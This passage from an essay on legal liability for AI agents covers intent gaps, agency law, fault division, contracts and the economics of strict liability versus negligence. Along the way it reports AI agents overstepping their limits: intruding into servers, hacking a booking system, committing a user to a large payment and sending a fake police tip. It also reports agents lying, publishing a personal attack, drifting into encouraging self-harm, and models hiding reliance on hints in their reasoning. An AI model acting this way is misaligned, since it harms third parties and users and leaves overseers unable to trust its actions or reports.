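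Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would impose similar liability on developers. It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Both proposals would also let states give injured people stronger protection, so a state could pass the institute's product bill and apply it alongside the federal rules.

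## Whose act it is when an agent causes harm, and who shares the loss

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in the autumn of 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Prosecutors could charge a person who did that on purpose, and anyone wrongly arrested because of the tip could sue that person. Both cases would require proof that the person knew the tip was false. A model is not a legal person, so if nobody at the developer wanted the tip sent, a court may find no person who knew it was false.

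### A wrong that nobody committed

Many wrongs require intent or knowledge. Fraud requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Battery requires an intent to make contact with another person's body. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's fraud or battery only because the employee committed one. An AI agent that does the same thing commits no fraud or battery, so vicarious liability doesn't apply.

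Companies, like AI systems, have no minds, so courts treat what employees know and intend as the company's own knowledge and intention. If a salesman lies to a customer, the company has lied. But when an AI sales agent makes up the same lie and no employee knows about it, the court has nobody's intention to attribute to the company.

This is the gap behind Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for an act that would be a crime if a person did it. Negligence and product liability already cover many physical injuries, so the gap is narrower than his warning suggests. It is widest for financial loss, where Ramakrishnan found his "remedial black hole". Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent falsely tells a steel supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, and the supplier cuts its own price by $50,000. If a human buyer had told that lie, the manufacturer would owe the supplier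 damages for fraud. With an AI agent there may be no fraud, and the limits on recovering purely financial loss would usually defeat the supplier's other claims. Contract law could perhaps let the supplier cancel the contract, even if the misstatement was innocent, but cancelling would be little use after the steel had been built into something.

A second gap opens when the victim can't find anyone to sue. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) distinguishes between agents with a hidden principal (the person they act for) and agents with no principal. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his colleagues find agents with no principal more worrying. For now, hidden principals are the more practical problem, because someone usually started the agent and pays for the computers it runs on, but a victim may have no way of learning who.

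### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways for a court to proceed without looking for a state of mind, both of which judges already use for people. The first is to presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. The second applies where the law would require a person to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly. The court would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

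They argue that an intent requirement exists largely to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must prove that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the words were. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet about things they are entitled to say, but a program has no freedom to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear.

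Developers hold back out of fear, as Tone argues about chatbots, so the justification is incomplete for speech. It is much stronger for an agent that hacks a booking system or lies about a rival's offer, because nobody needs legal leeway to do either.

The two methods can also give opposite answers, which is the more serious difficulty. If a court attributes an intent to deceive to the purchasing agent, the manufacturer owes the steel supplier $50,000, however carefully it chose and supervised the software. If the court instead asks whether the manufacturer acted reasonably, the supplier must prove carelessness, and the rule against recovering purely financial loss may apply again. Ayres and Balkin leave the most important choice open, because they accept that the right standard might be negligence, strict liability or the very high duty of a fiduciary (someone, such as a trustee, who must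 put a client's interests first).

They do offer a principle that helps to make it: nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent in place of a person. The manufacturer would have had to pay for a human buyer's lie even if it hadn't been careless itself, so it should pay for the agent's lie too. The principle is less useful for deciding what the developer owes, because the developer doesn't employ the buyer, whether human or AI.

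### Legal duties for the agents themselves

A more ambitious solution is to make the agent itself capable of committing a legal wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends treating agents as "legal actors" that have duties but no rights. An AI could then literally violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as a person can. The more cautious alternative is a legal fiction in which the court asks whether the conduct would have been illegal if a person had done it.

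Either version supplies the missing wrong, but a court would still have to decide whose agent it was. Older cases about borrowed workers show how hard that can be. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores told him which cargo to move, but he worked the crane in his own way and testified that he took no orders from anybody. Britain's highest court held the harbour board liable. A hospital that rents an agent is much like the stevedores. It says which patient to treat, while the developer's training largely determines how the agent does so. But the hospital may also set the dose limits and can switch the agent off, which gives it more control than the stevedores had.

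Specialists in agency law mostly dislike treating AI systems as legal agents. One is Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the American Law Institute's current Restatement of agency law. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews her argument with approval. Agency is a relationship in which two persons consent to one acting for the other and under the other's control. The agent is also liable for its own wrongs, so it needs assets to pay damages. Software meets none of these conditions, and DeMott classifies an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland likewise calls "AI agent" a technological label, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026).

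Applying agency law to AI agents would also bring in rules that supporters of this approach may not want. One rule treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent learns on the job. If an agent read every chart in a hospital, the law might treat the hospital as knowing everything in them, including a drug allergy that no doctor had noticed. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation. Mik is doubtful, because the rule developed around what people remember, and it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". This seems manageable for charts and messages, since a log can record what the agent opened, but it is far harder for facts the model picked up in training.

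A worse danger in giving agents duties is that defendants could shift blame onto them. In many US states a jury can assign a share of the fault to someone who isn't in court. If an agent were legally capable of fault, a developer could ask the jury to assign it 60 per cent, and where each defendant pays only its own share, the victim would lose that 60 per cent. Any statute that gives agents duties must therefore make some solvent person or company pay the agent's share. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI and likewise insist that liability must ultimately attach to people or organisations.

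With such a rule, actual duties and the fiction lead to nearly the same tort judgments. The fiction is the simpler change because legislators can write it into a liability statute without deciding what an AI system is.

### AB 316 and the CLAIM Act

California has barred one version of the scapegoat argument. Assembly Bill 316 became law in October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. Under it, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on how to divide responsibility for what agents do, Yao (2026) sees the law as a break with the idea that an AI system's autonomous action cuts the link between a company and the harm.

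The law is useful in cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where a developer might otherwise argue that its agents' unexpected choices were a new cause of the harm. However, it removes a defence without creating a claim, so the steel supplier would still have to prove fraud, and its case lacks anyone who intended to deceive. Defendants can also still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. They can say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which may sound to a jury very much like the argument the legislature banned.

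Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would go much further. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc writes. Trahan released the proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

Strict liability for developers would compensate victims even when the developer was careful, whereas negligence would leave them with nothing. But harm alone can't be enough for liability, because agents often cause losses that nobody should have to pay for. An agent that books its user the last cheap seat on a flight, for example, harms the next person who wanted it. The obvious test for which harms count is whether the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it. Developers would then be liable much as employers are for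 their staff. They would pay for an agent's lies and break-ins without proof that they had been careless, but not for losses caused by ordinary competition.

The CLAIM Act puts this burden on the developer, whereas Ayres and Balkin's principle would put it first on the business that used the agent. The Institute for Law & AI has recommended to Congress that where models act without human oversight, the law should impute liability to a responsible human or corporate actor, but it does not choose between the developer and the business. The recommendation is sound but incomplete, because in most lawsuits the defendants will dispute which of them is responsible.

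### Early cases on whose act it was

Judges have begun to decide whose act it is when an AI agent causes harm, in cases where intent either didn't matter or wasn't in doubt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal awarded the man about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

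The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. Mik uses this against DeMott's suggestion that courts could borrow the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a principal that led outsiders to reasonably believe its agent had permission. That doctrine assumes the customer sees two parties, an agent and a principal. Someone dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon probably sees only Amazon, in which case agency law is unnecessary. A German court reasoned similarly in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it described as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*).

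In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that more than 100 employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him, one of them before two in the morning and within an hour of his application. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, let him pursue Workday itself as an agent of those employers, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which their own staff used to do. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country.

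The agent in that ruling is Workday, a company with money and lawyers, not its software. Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed. Those require proof that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, but not proof of intent. *Mobley* is therefore a good guide to suing a vendor whose product makes decisions for its customers, but it doesn't help a claimant who has to prove intent.

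*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether an agent's act counts as its user's. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and its California equivalent, alleging that Comet passed its agent off as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent does only what its user has asked it to do and is entitled to do. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's password-protected pages. She found it likely that the agent entered with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold later that month.

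*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports Chesney's view. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent did not protect a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity has the stronger argument in one respect, because if a customer may ask a friend to log in and buy a kettle, it isn't obvious why software should be different. But if every act of the agent is the user's act, as Perplexity's position implies, the user may also have to pay when the agent buys forty kettles by mistake.

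Intent was easy to find in Amazon's case because people at Perplexity designed Comet to shop on Amazon and carried on after a warning. Cases that test Weil's gap will be more like the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody had chosen the target.

### Dividing the loss

A court that finds several parties liable has to divide the damages among them. Ayres and Balkin describe a typical chain in which one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to users. They think each should owe a duty that fits its role. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

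Suppose an agent opens the wrong valve in a factory and escaping gas injures a neighbour. The neighbour's medical bills and lost earnings come to $1.2 million, and the jury adds $800,000 for pain and suffering. It finds all three companies involved negligent and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, 30 per cent to the factory owner and 20 per cent to the integrator. The integrator, which connected the agent to the valve controller, is bankrupt.

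Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole $2 million from any one of the companies, while under several liability each company owes only its own share. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses and several liability for pain and suffering.

| Rule | What the neighbour recovers | Who bears the bankrupt integrator's $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $2 million | The developer and the factory owner |
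| Several | $1.6 million | The neighbour |
| California | $1.84 million | The developer and factory owner bear $240,000, the neighbour $160,000 |

A company that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others, a right lawyers call contribution. If the factory owner pays the full $2 million, it can claim $1 million from the developer, which is the developer's own share. Courts usually also split the bankrupt company's share in proportion to fault. This adds $250,000 to the developer's share, so the developer pays $1.25 million in total and the factory owner bears the remaining $750,000.

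Joint and several liability suits agents better than several liability does. A neighbour who never used the system had no say in which small firm installed it, whereas the developer and the factory owner could both have checked. The victim also does not have to show exactly which layer of the software failed, as long as each company's carelessness contributed. The usual objection is that a rich defendant with a small share of the fault ends up paying for everyone, and developers would often be that defendant. The objection is fair when the share is 5 per cent, and some states address it by applying the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold.

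Comparative fault also reduces the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault. This will matter to users who set an agent a reckless task or ignored its warnings, but seldom to third parties. The bystanders in *Benavides* were not at fault but still collected only a third of their losses from Tesla, because Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share.

Several proposals would change how liability for AI harms is divided. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems. The National Law Review reports that under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This gives a hospital a reason to check a developer's finances before buying. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes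 (2026) would make every frontier developer in the chain jointly and severally liable, with contribution in proportion to causal share, and would exempt deployers and users. The exemption is too generous in the valve example. A factory owner that had disabled an alarm would owe nothing under the bill, although the neighbour could still sue it for ordinary negligence.

### Contracts that move the loss

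Companies also divide losses in advance by contract, mainly through caps and indemnities. A cap limits what the developer owes its customer, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. An indemnity requires one party to reimburse the other for claims that outsiders bring.

Neither clause binds the injured neighbour, who never signed anything. The contract in *Mersey Docks* provided that the crane driver would count as the stevedores' employee, but the judges held that this could not determine who was liable to the injured man. Such clauses can still determine who bears the loss in the end. If the factory owner agreed to indemnify the developer for everything the agent does, the developer can pay the neighbour $1.25 million and then recover it from the factory owner. Under a capped contract, a factory owner that paid $40,000 a year for the software could recover at most $40,000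 for its own wrecked machinery.

US courts generally enforce such terms between businesses, though they often require very clear wording before a company can shift the cost of its own negligence. In California, a company can't use a contract to excuse its own fraud or wilful injury. The intent gap weakens that limit for agents. When an agent defrauds someone on its own initiative, the developer can argue that it committed no fraud itself and that the clause therefore stands.

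An indemnity makes sense if the customer controls the danger. A hospital that insists on removing a dose limit should bear the consequences, and a developer is entitled to get that in writing. An indemnity makes much less sense for a flaw in the model, which the hospital can neither see nor fix. Large customers can negotiate, but a small clinic that accepts standard terms probably can't, and it may not notice the clause until it has lost a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI suggests some limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities to avoid responsibility, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would protect downstream companies from such contracts in catastrophic cases. A narrower rule would allow indemnities for the customer's own choices and refuse them for the model's behaviour.

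### Yao's framework and the Davos sponsorship

The percentages in the valve example had no stated basis. A jury needs some way to arrive at them, and Yiheng Yao of Stanford University offers one that doesn't require looking inside the model. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans. For example, two people painting a house together each leave room for the other's part and adjust when the other does something unexpected. Yao argues that AI agents imitate a planning partner well enough for people to rely on them as one, but doesn't claim that they form intentions in this way. In Yao's view, harm tends to follow when the agent's actions depart from the apparent plan.

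Courts would classify each harmful action by the relationship between the person and the system, then apply the rule for the equivalent relationship between people.

| Relationship | Example | Human rule that Yao borrows | Who tends to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person directs each step of a tool | Using a search engine | None; ordinary product and warning rules apply | The maker, if the tool is defective |
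| The agent chooses how to reach the person's goal | Booking a flight | A client isn't usually liable for an independent contractor's methods | The developer or deployer, unless the person approved the method |
| The person carries out the system's plan | Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases ChatGPT had invented | A professional must question a consultant's advice | The professional, or the developer if the interface hid how uncertain the answer was |
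| The agent leaves the person behind and pursues something else | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm | An employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons the job for purposes of his own | The developer, for a defective design |

Both of the middle rows are forms of joint planning. A single incident can also move between rows. The Matplotlib agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh started with its operator's goal of fixing bugs and blogging about the work. By Yao's account, it went beyond what the operator had asked when it responded to the rejection of its code with a personal attack, and publishing the post without approval then raised the question of whether the design should have required a check before publication.

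Yao's best worked example is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

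To classify the sponsorship, a court would put four questions to the log:

1. Had a person set a goal? Heyneman had: access to Davos.
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one? It does. The agent wrote to contacts, negotiated, and bought a sponsorship because sponsors get in.
3. Was the step within the permissions he had granted? Sending messages was. Nothing in the reported request covered a payment of this size.
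4. Did the agent cross a high-risk line, such as a large financial commitment, without asking him? It did.

Given the second answer, the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal, but by a method he hadn't approved, so the rule about contractors applies. Yao would hold the developer, the deployer or the maker of the tool responsible if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given it unrestricted authority to sign contracts. The confirmation step is one of four safeguards in Yao's Reasonable Agent standard, along with honest signals of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs.

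This is a sensible account of who was at fault, but it skips two legal obstacles. One is that the organisers could argue that Heyneman had agreed to pay, and his complaint about the developer would not defeat their claim. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the terms, and they would not let a principal object that he didn't know what his AI agent was doing. If the businessman thought he was writing to Heyneman himself, he had even less reason to doubt the offer. Swiss law might have governed the question, but a user in Heyneman's position should not assume he can avoid paying.

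The other is that his loss was purely financial. The rules that bar the steel supplier's claim would also apply to a negligence or product liability claim against the developer, so his rights would probably depend on the developer's terms of service, which are likely to limit them. Yao's framework identifies the party that should bear the loss, but current law may give Heyneman no way to make that party pay.

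The comparison with contractors also rewards deployers for supervising less, which matters more in a hospital than in Davos. A client escapes liability for a contractor's methods partly because the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no money, so Yao reasonably sends the victim to the developer instead. But a hospital that approves each dose has controlled the agent's method and so loses the protection it would have kept by letting the agent run. The law on human contractors limits this problem with exceptions that keep some duties with the client whoever does the work, and courts would need to apply them generously to agents. For harm to third parties, the comparison with employers is a safer starting point, because the business that put the agent to work pays first and then recovers from the developer whatever share was the developer's fault.

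In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Riedl (2025) prefers preventing the problem with software to adapting rules made for people. Modern software divides work between a client that makes requests and a server that can refuse them, and Riedl argues that this can constrain an AI agent more firmly than the law constrains a human one. A payment server that rejected any commitment above 500 francs would have protected Heyneman, whatever the agent had promised. The argument is convincing for payments, but the Hugging Face intrusion shows its limit, because those agents got into servers that were supposed to keep them out.

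### Who keeps the logs

All of this depends on a record of what the person asked for, what the agent did and who approved it. The developer or deployer usually controls that record and also has the most to lose from it, a conflict Yao acknowledges. If logs are missing, incomplete or selectively kept, courts could infer that the full logs would have hurt whoever controlled them, or require that party to prove it wasn't to blame.

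The first of those remedies is weaker than it sounds. US companies must preserve evidence once they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, but an agent may have run for months before anyone expects one. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Carelessness isn't enough, and the rule doesn't apply to logs that never existed. If an agent deleted its own logs, the claimant would again have to prove intent, even though no person had intended the deletion.

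Yao's other suggestion is stronger because it avoids the rules of evidence. A system that can move money or open a valve without leaving a reliable record is badly designed, so the missing log is proof of a defect. Tamper-evident logging is cheap compared with most safety measures, and aviation has followed the same principle for decades. The claimant would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, and a better log would not have stopped the valve from opening. Without the shift in the burden of proof, a developer could therefore admit that its logging was poor and still win on causation.

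Legislators could also require logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is short when an injured person often has two or three years to sue.

Even a complete log needs careful reading, because Yao's second question relies partly on the goals an agent declares as it works, and the model writes those declarations itself. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that reason in writing often relied on a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A court should therefore trust the record of actions, such as messages sent and payments made, more than the agent's explanation of them. The actions would be enough in the Davos case, but in a case about whether a chatbot "drifted" from its user's goals, there may be little evidence besides words, and two experts could read the same transcript and disagree about when the drift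 began.

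## What each liability rule gives developers reason to do

Economists judge liability rules mainly by what they lead a developer to do before anyone is hurt. Much of this work uses a model that Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

### Shavell's model

A developer chooses how much to spend on safety, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm H. Society bears both the cost of the safety work and the harm, so the best level of spending is the one that minimises

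**x + p(x)H**

The developer minimises a different sum, x plus the damages it expects to pay. In the model, a liability rule works well if minimising either sum leads to the same choice.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm and the developer has three options. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns show what each option costs the developer under each rule.

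| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2% | 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Spending $4 million is best for society because it prevents $6 million of expected harm. Spending another $6 million would be safer, but it would prevent only $2 million more in expected harm.

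Without liability, the developer spends nothing. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's and it spends $4 million. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would apply the Hand formula one step at a time and treat $4 million as reasonable care. The developer would pay for accidents only if it had spent less than that, so $4 million is again its cheapest choice.

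Both rules therefore produce the same level of care, a result that *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits to a 1973 paper by the economist John Prather Brown. But the developer bears the remaining $4 million of expected harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Courts also need to know much less under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also work out what the developer spent and what it should have spent.

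The model assumes that the developer knows the odds, cares only about average costs and can pay the damages in full. It also assumes that courts make no mistakes and that lawsuits cost nothing. The case for one rule over the other depends mostly on what happens when these assumptions fail, or when the developer has more to decide than how much to spend.

### Safety work that a court cannot see

Suppose the developer could spend another $1 million on training the agent more carefully. This would cut the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but no court could tell whether the developer had done it. The total cost to society would fall to $7 million: $4 million of visible precautions, $1 million of training and $2 million of expected harm.

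Under negligence, the developer skips the training because it has already met the visible standard and pays nothing for accidents. The training would only raise its costs from $4 million to $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer does the training because spending $1 million on it saves $2 million in expected damages.

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Shavell illustrates the same point with a driver. A court can establish how fast the driver was going, but it can't find out how often the driver usually looks in the rear-view mirror. A negligence standard therefore covers speed but not use of the mirror. A driver who pays for every accident has a reason to attend to both.

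Much of the work on alignment is hard for a court to check. A court can establish whether a pump had a dose limit, whether someone was monitoring a test and whether the developer ran the usual evaluations, but it can hardly tell how hard the researchers looked for training tasks that reward cheating, or whether they investigated a strange result instead of rerunning the test until it went away. Even if a court could see all of this, it would not know how much was enough. Shavell notes that a negligence standard also tends to leave out precautions whose proper level is hard to calculate.

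A negligence rule may therefore lead developers to spend their safety budgets on work that looks good in court. A developer with $1 million left to spend might choose an outside audit that finds little over training research that would have prevented more accidents, because a jury will understand an audit.

Lawsuits can reveal some of the hidden work. Ramakrishnan points out that claimants who must prove carelessness have a strong reason to search a company's records, and that publicity about what they find can deter companies more than the damages do. Several of the suits over ChatGPT, including *Raine*, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Searching records helps when a company overruled its safety staff and left emails about it, but is much less useful when nobody proposed the experiment that would have found the problem.

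Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer carelessness from flagrant behaviour, would also help. Suppose a developer takes all the visible precautions, but after an accident a jury still finds it careless with probability q. The unseen training then saves the developer q × $2 million, so it is worth its $1 million cost only if q is above 50 per cent. If developers can usually rebut the inference by pointing to their audits and monitoring, they still have no reason to pay for the training. If they usually can't, negligence works much like strict liability for these accidents.

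Strict liability also works only under certain conditions. In the example, the developer stops paying for the training if victims can recover less than half of their losses, because the training then saves it less than $1 million. Limits on claims for purely financial loss could have this effect when an agent hacks companies, and so could the developer's inability to pay the damages. If the developer's researchers can't tell whether the training works, no liability rule will solve that problem, but strict liability gives the developer a reason to find out.

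### How widely to use an agent

A developer also decides how many agents to sell and for which jobs. Shavell calls this the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care. Even a careful driver causes roughly twice as many accidents by driving twice as far.

Suppose each sale of an agent to a hospital group requires $4 million of visible precautions and still leaves $4 million of expected harm. Four groups value the agent at $20 million, $10 million, $6 million and $3 million, and each would pay its full value. Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the precautions and the harm, or $8 million per sale, so it sells only to the first two groups. Under negligence, it pays only for the precautions, so it also sells to the third group, for a profit of $2 million. That third sale leaves society $2 million worse off, because the precautions and harm cost $8 million and the agent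 is worth only $6 million to the group.

In a competitive market, prices have the same effect. Under strict liability, the price of an agent includes the expected cost of the harm it does to strangers. Under negligence, the price covers only production and precautions, so customers buy too many agents. Shavell adds that this difference matters only for activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful. It could matter a great deal for an agent that controls a power grid, though it would hardly matter for one that sorts email.

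Gabriel Weil uses a similar argument in favour of strict liability for the most advanced models. He argues that if nobody yet knows how to prevent some dangerous behaviour, a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

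Ramakrishnan is right about releases that no reasonable company would make. A jury can decide that a developer should have kept a model off the market, but it can't sensibly decide that the developer should have sold the model to two hospital groups instead of three. Negligence liability can therefore prevent the worst releases and still allow too much use of agents that are each defensible on their own.

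Shavell (2018) argues that courts make a serious mistake when they rule out strict liability for common activities, because some common activities cause a lot of harm. His argument applies well to AI agents, which are likely to cause more total harm as more hospitals and factories adopt them.

### Accidents that both sides can prevent

The people who run an agent can often prevent accidents too, although the discussion so far has assumed that only the developer can. They may stop trying if the developer always pays for the harm.

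Suppose an agent that controls a factory's valves could wreck $100,000 of the owner's machinery. The developer can reduce the risk by spending $3,000 on better limits, and the owner can reduce it by spending $2,000 to check the pressure alarms. The accident probabilities in the table come from one of Shavell's examples.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
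|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 15% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Only the owner | $2,000 | 12% | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Only the developer | $3,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Both | $5,000 | 6% | $6,000 | $11,000 |

It is best if both take care. Under plain strict liability, the owner gets full compensation for any accident, so the owner has no reason to check the alarms, and the total is $13,000.

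A contributory negligence defence solves this. The developer is strictly liable unless the owner was careless, in which case the owner recovers nothing. Skipping the alarm checks would save the owner $2,000 but leave it with $10,000 of expected losses, so it does the checks. The developer expects to pay for accidents because it expects owners to be careful, so it spends $3,000 to cut its expected damages from $12,000 to $6,000.

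Comparative fault, the rule in most US states, only reduces a careless owner's damages, but it can work just as well. With these figures, the owner will check the alarms as long as carelessness would reduce its damages by more than 20 per cent.

The defence is less effective if the court can't see how careful the owner was. It may be easy to prove that nobody tested an alarm for a year, but very hard to prove that an operator was only half watching the screen. Under strict liability with the defence, the developer has a reason to take precautions that nobody can see, but the owner doesn't. Under negligence, the owner has that reason and the developer doesn't, because a careful developer pays nothing and the owner bears the loss. The choice of rule should therefore depend partly on whose unseen effort matters more, which is increasingly the developer's as agents need less supervision.

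The defence also assumes that the person who could have taken care is the one who was hurt. If a nurse ignores a pump's alarm and the patient is hurt, it would be absurd to reduce the patient's damages for the nurse's mistake. Contribution works better here, because a hospital that has to pay its share of the damages has much the same incentive to take care as the factory owner, unless its contract shifts the cost back to the developer.

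No ordinary liability rule gives both the developer and its customers reason to choose the right level of activity. If the developer pays for accidents, its customers have too little reason to limit their use of the agent, and if the customers bear the losses, the developer has too little reason to limit sales. Shavell describes an alternative in which the injurer pays the government for the harm and the victims bear their own losses. Both sides would then have the right incentives, but an injured patient would receive no compensation.

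### Useful systems that developers might withhold

In the hospital example, customers paid the developer the full value of what its agents did for them. But Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is about models whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them.

He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers are worth $10 million to the public, the developer earns $2 million from them, and they cause $3 million of expected harm even after reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by answering, so it trains the model to refuse, and society loses $7 million of net benefit. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it answers carelessly, so it has a reason to answer with care.

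Shavell and Weil reply that the government should keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. A subsidy would work in theory, but Ramakrishnan points out that it would have to be extremely precise. If the government gave a developer $2 million a year for making medical AI, the developer could take the money and still have the model refuse to answer questions about doses. The government would have to make the subsidy depend on the model answering those questions, and would need a similar scheme for thousands of other uses.

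Ramakrishnan argues that users can deliberately misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that the developer could hardly predict them all or buy insurance against them.

These arguments make a strong case against strict liability for everything a model does. They are less persuasive when an agent breaks into a gym's booking system for a user who only wanted a place in a class. Nobody benefits from agents that hack without being asked, so no useful service is lost if the developer stops the hacking. A developer that did not know how to stop it could withdraw the whole booking agent, but customers who value the agent would pay something towards the risk.

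### Tests, lawsuits and mistakes by courts

The liability rule also affects how much developers are discouraged from running safety tests. Suppose a $200,000 test would reveal a flaw that the $1 million of unseen training would fix. Under strict liability, the developer spends $1.2 million on both and saves $2 million. Under negligence, the test creates a record of the flaw, and a developer that did nothing about it would look careless, so it would have to pay for the training too. Its costs would rise from $4 million to $5.2 million. It can avoid this increase by not running the test, unless the test was so obvious that skipping it was careless.

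Strict liability solves only part of the problem. Ramakrishnan notes that evidence of a known danger can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the developer, because that evidence can be enough to make it liable. For example, a developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can log every use, or publish the model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in an attack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. The developer benefits from the missing evidence under either rule, but under negligence a jury might find that publishing the model was careless.

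This objection is strongest when an AI system leads to harm through another person's actions. An agent connected to a pump or a controller normally leaves a record on the hospital's or factory's equipment, so its developer gains less by avoiding evidence of causation.

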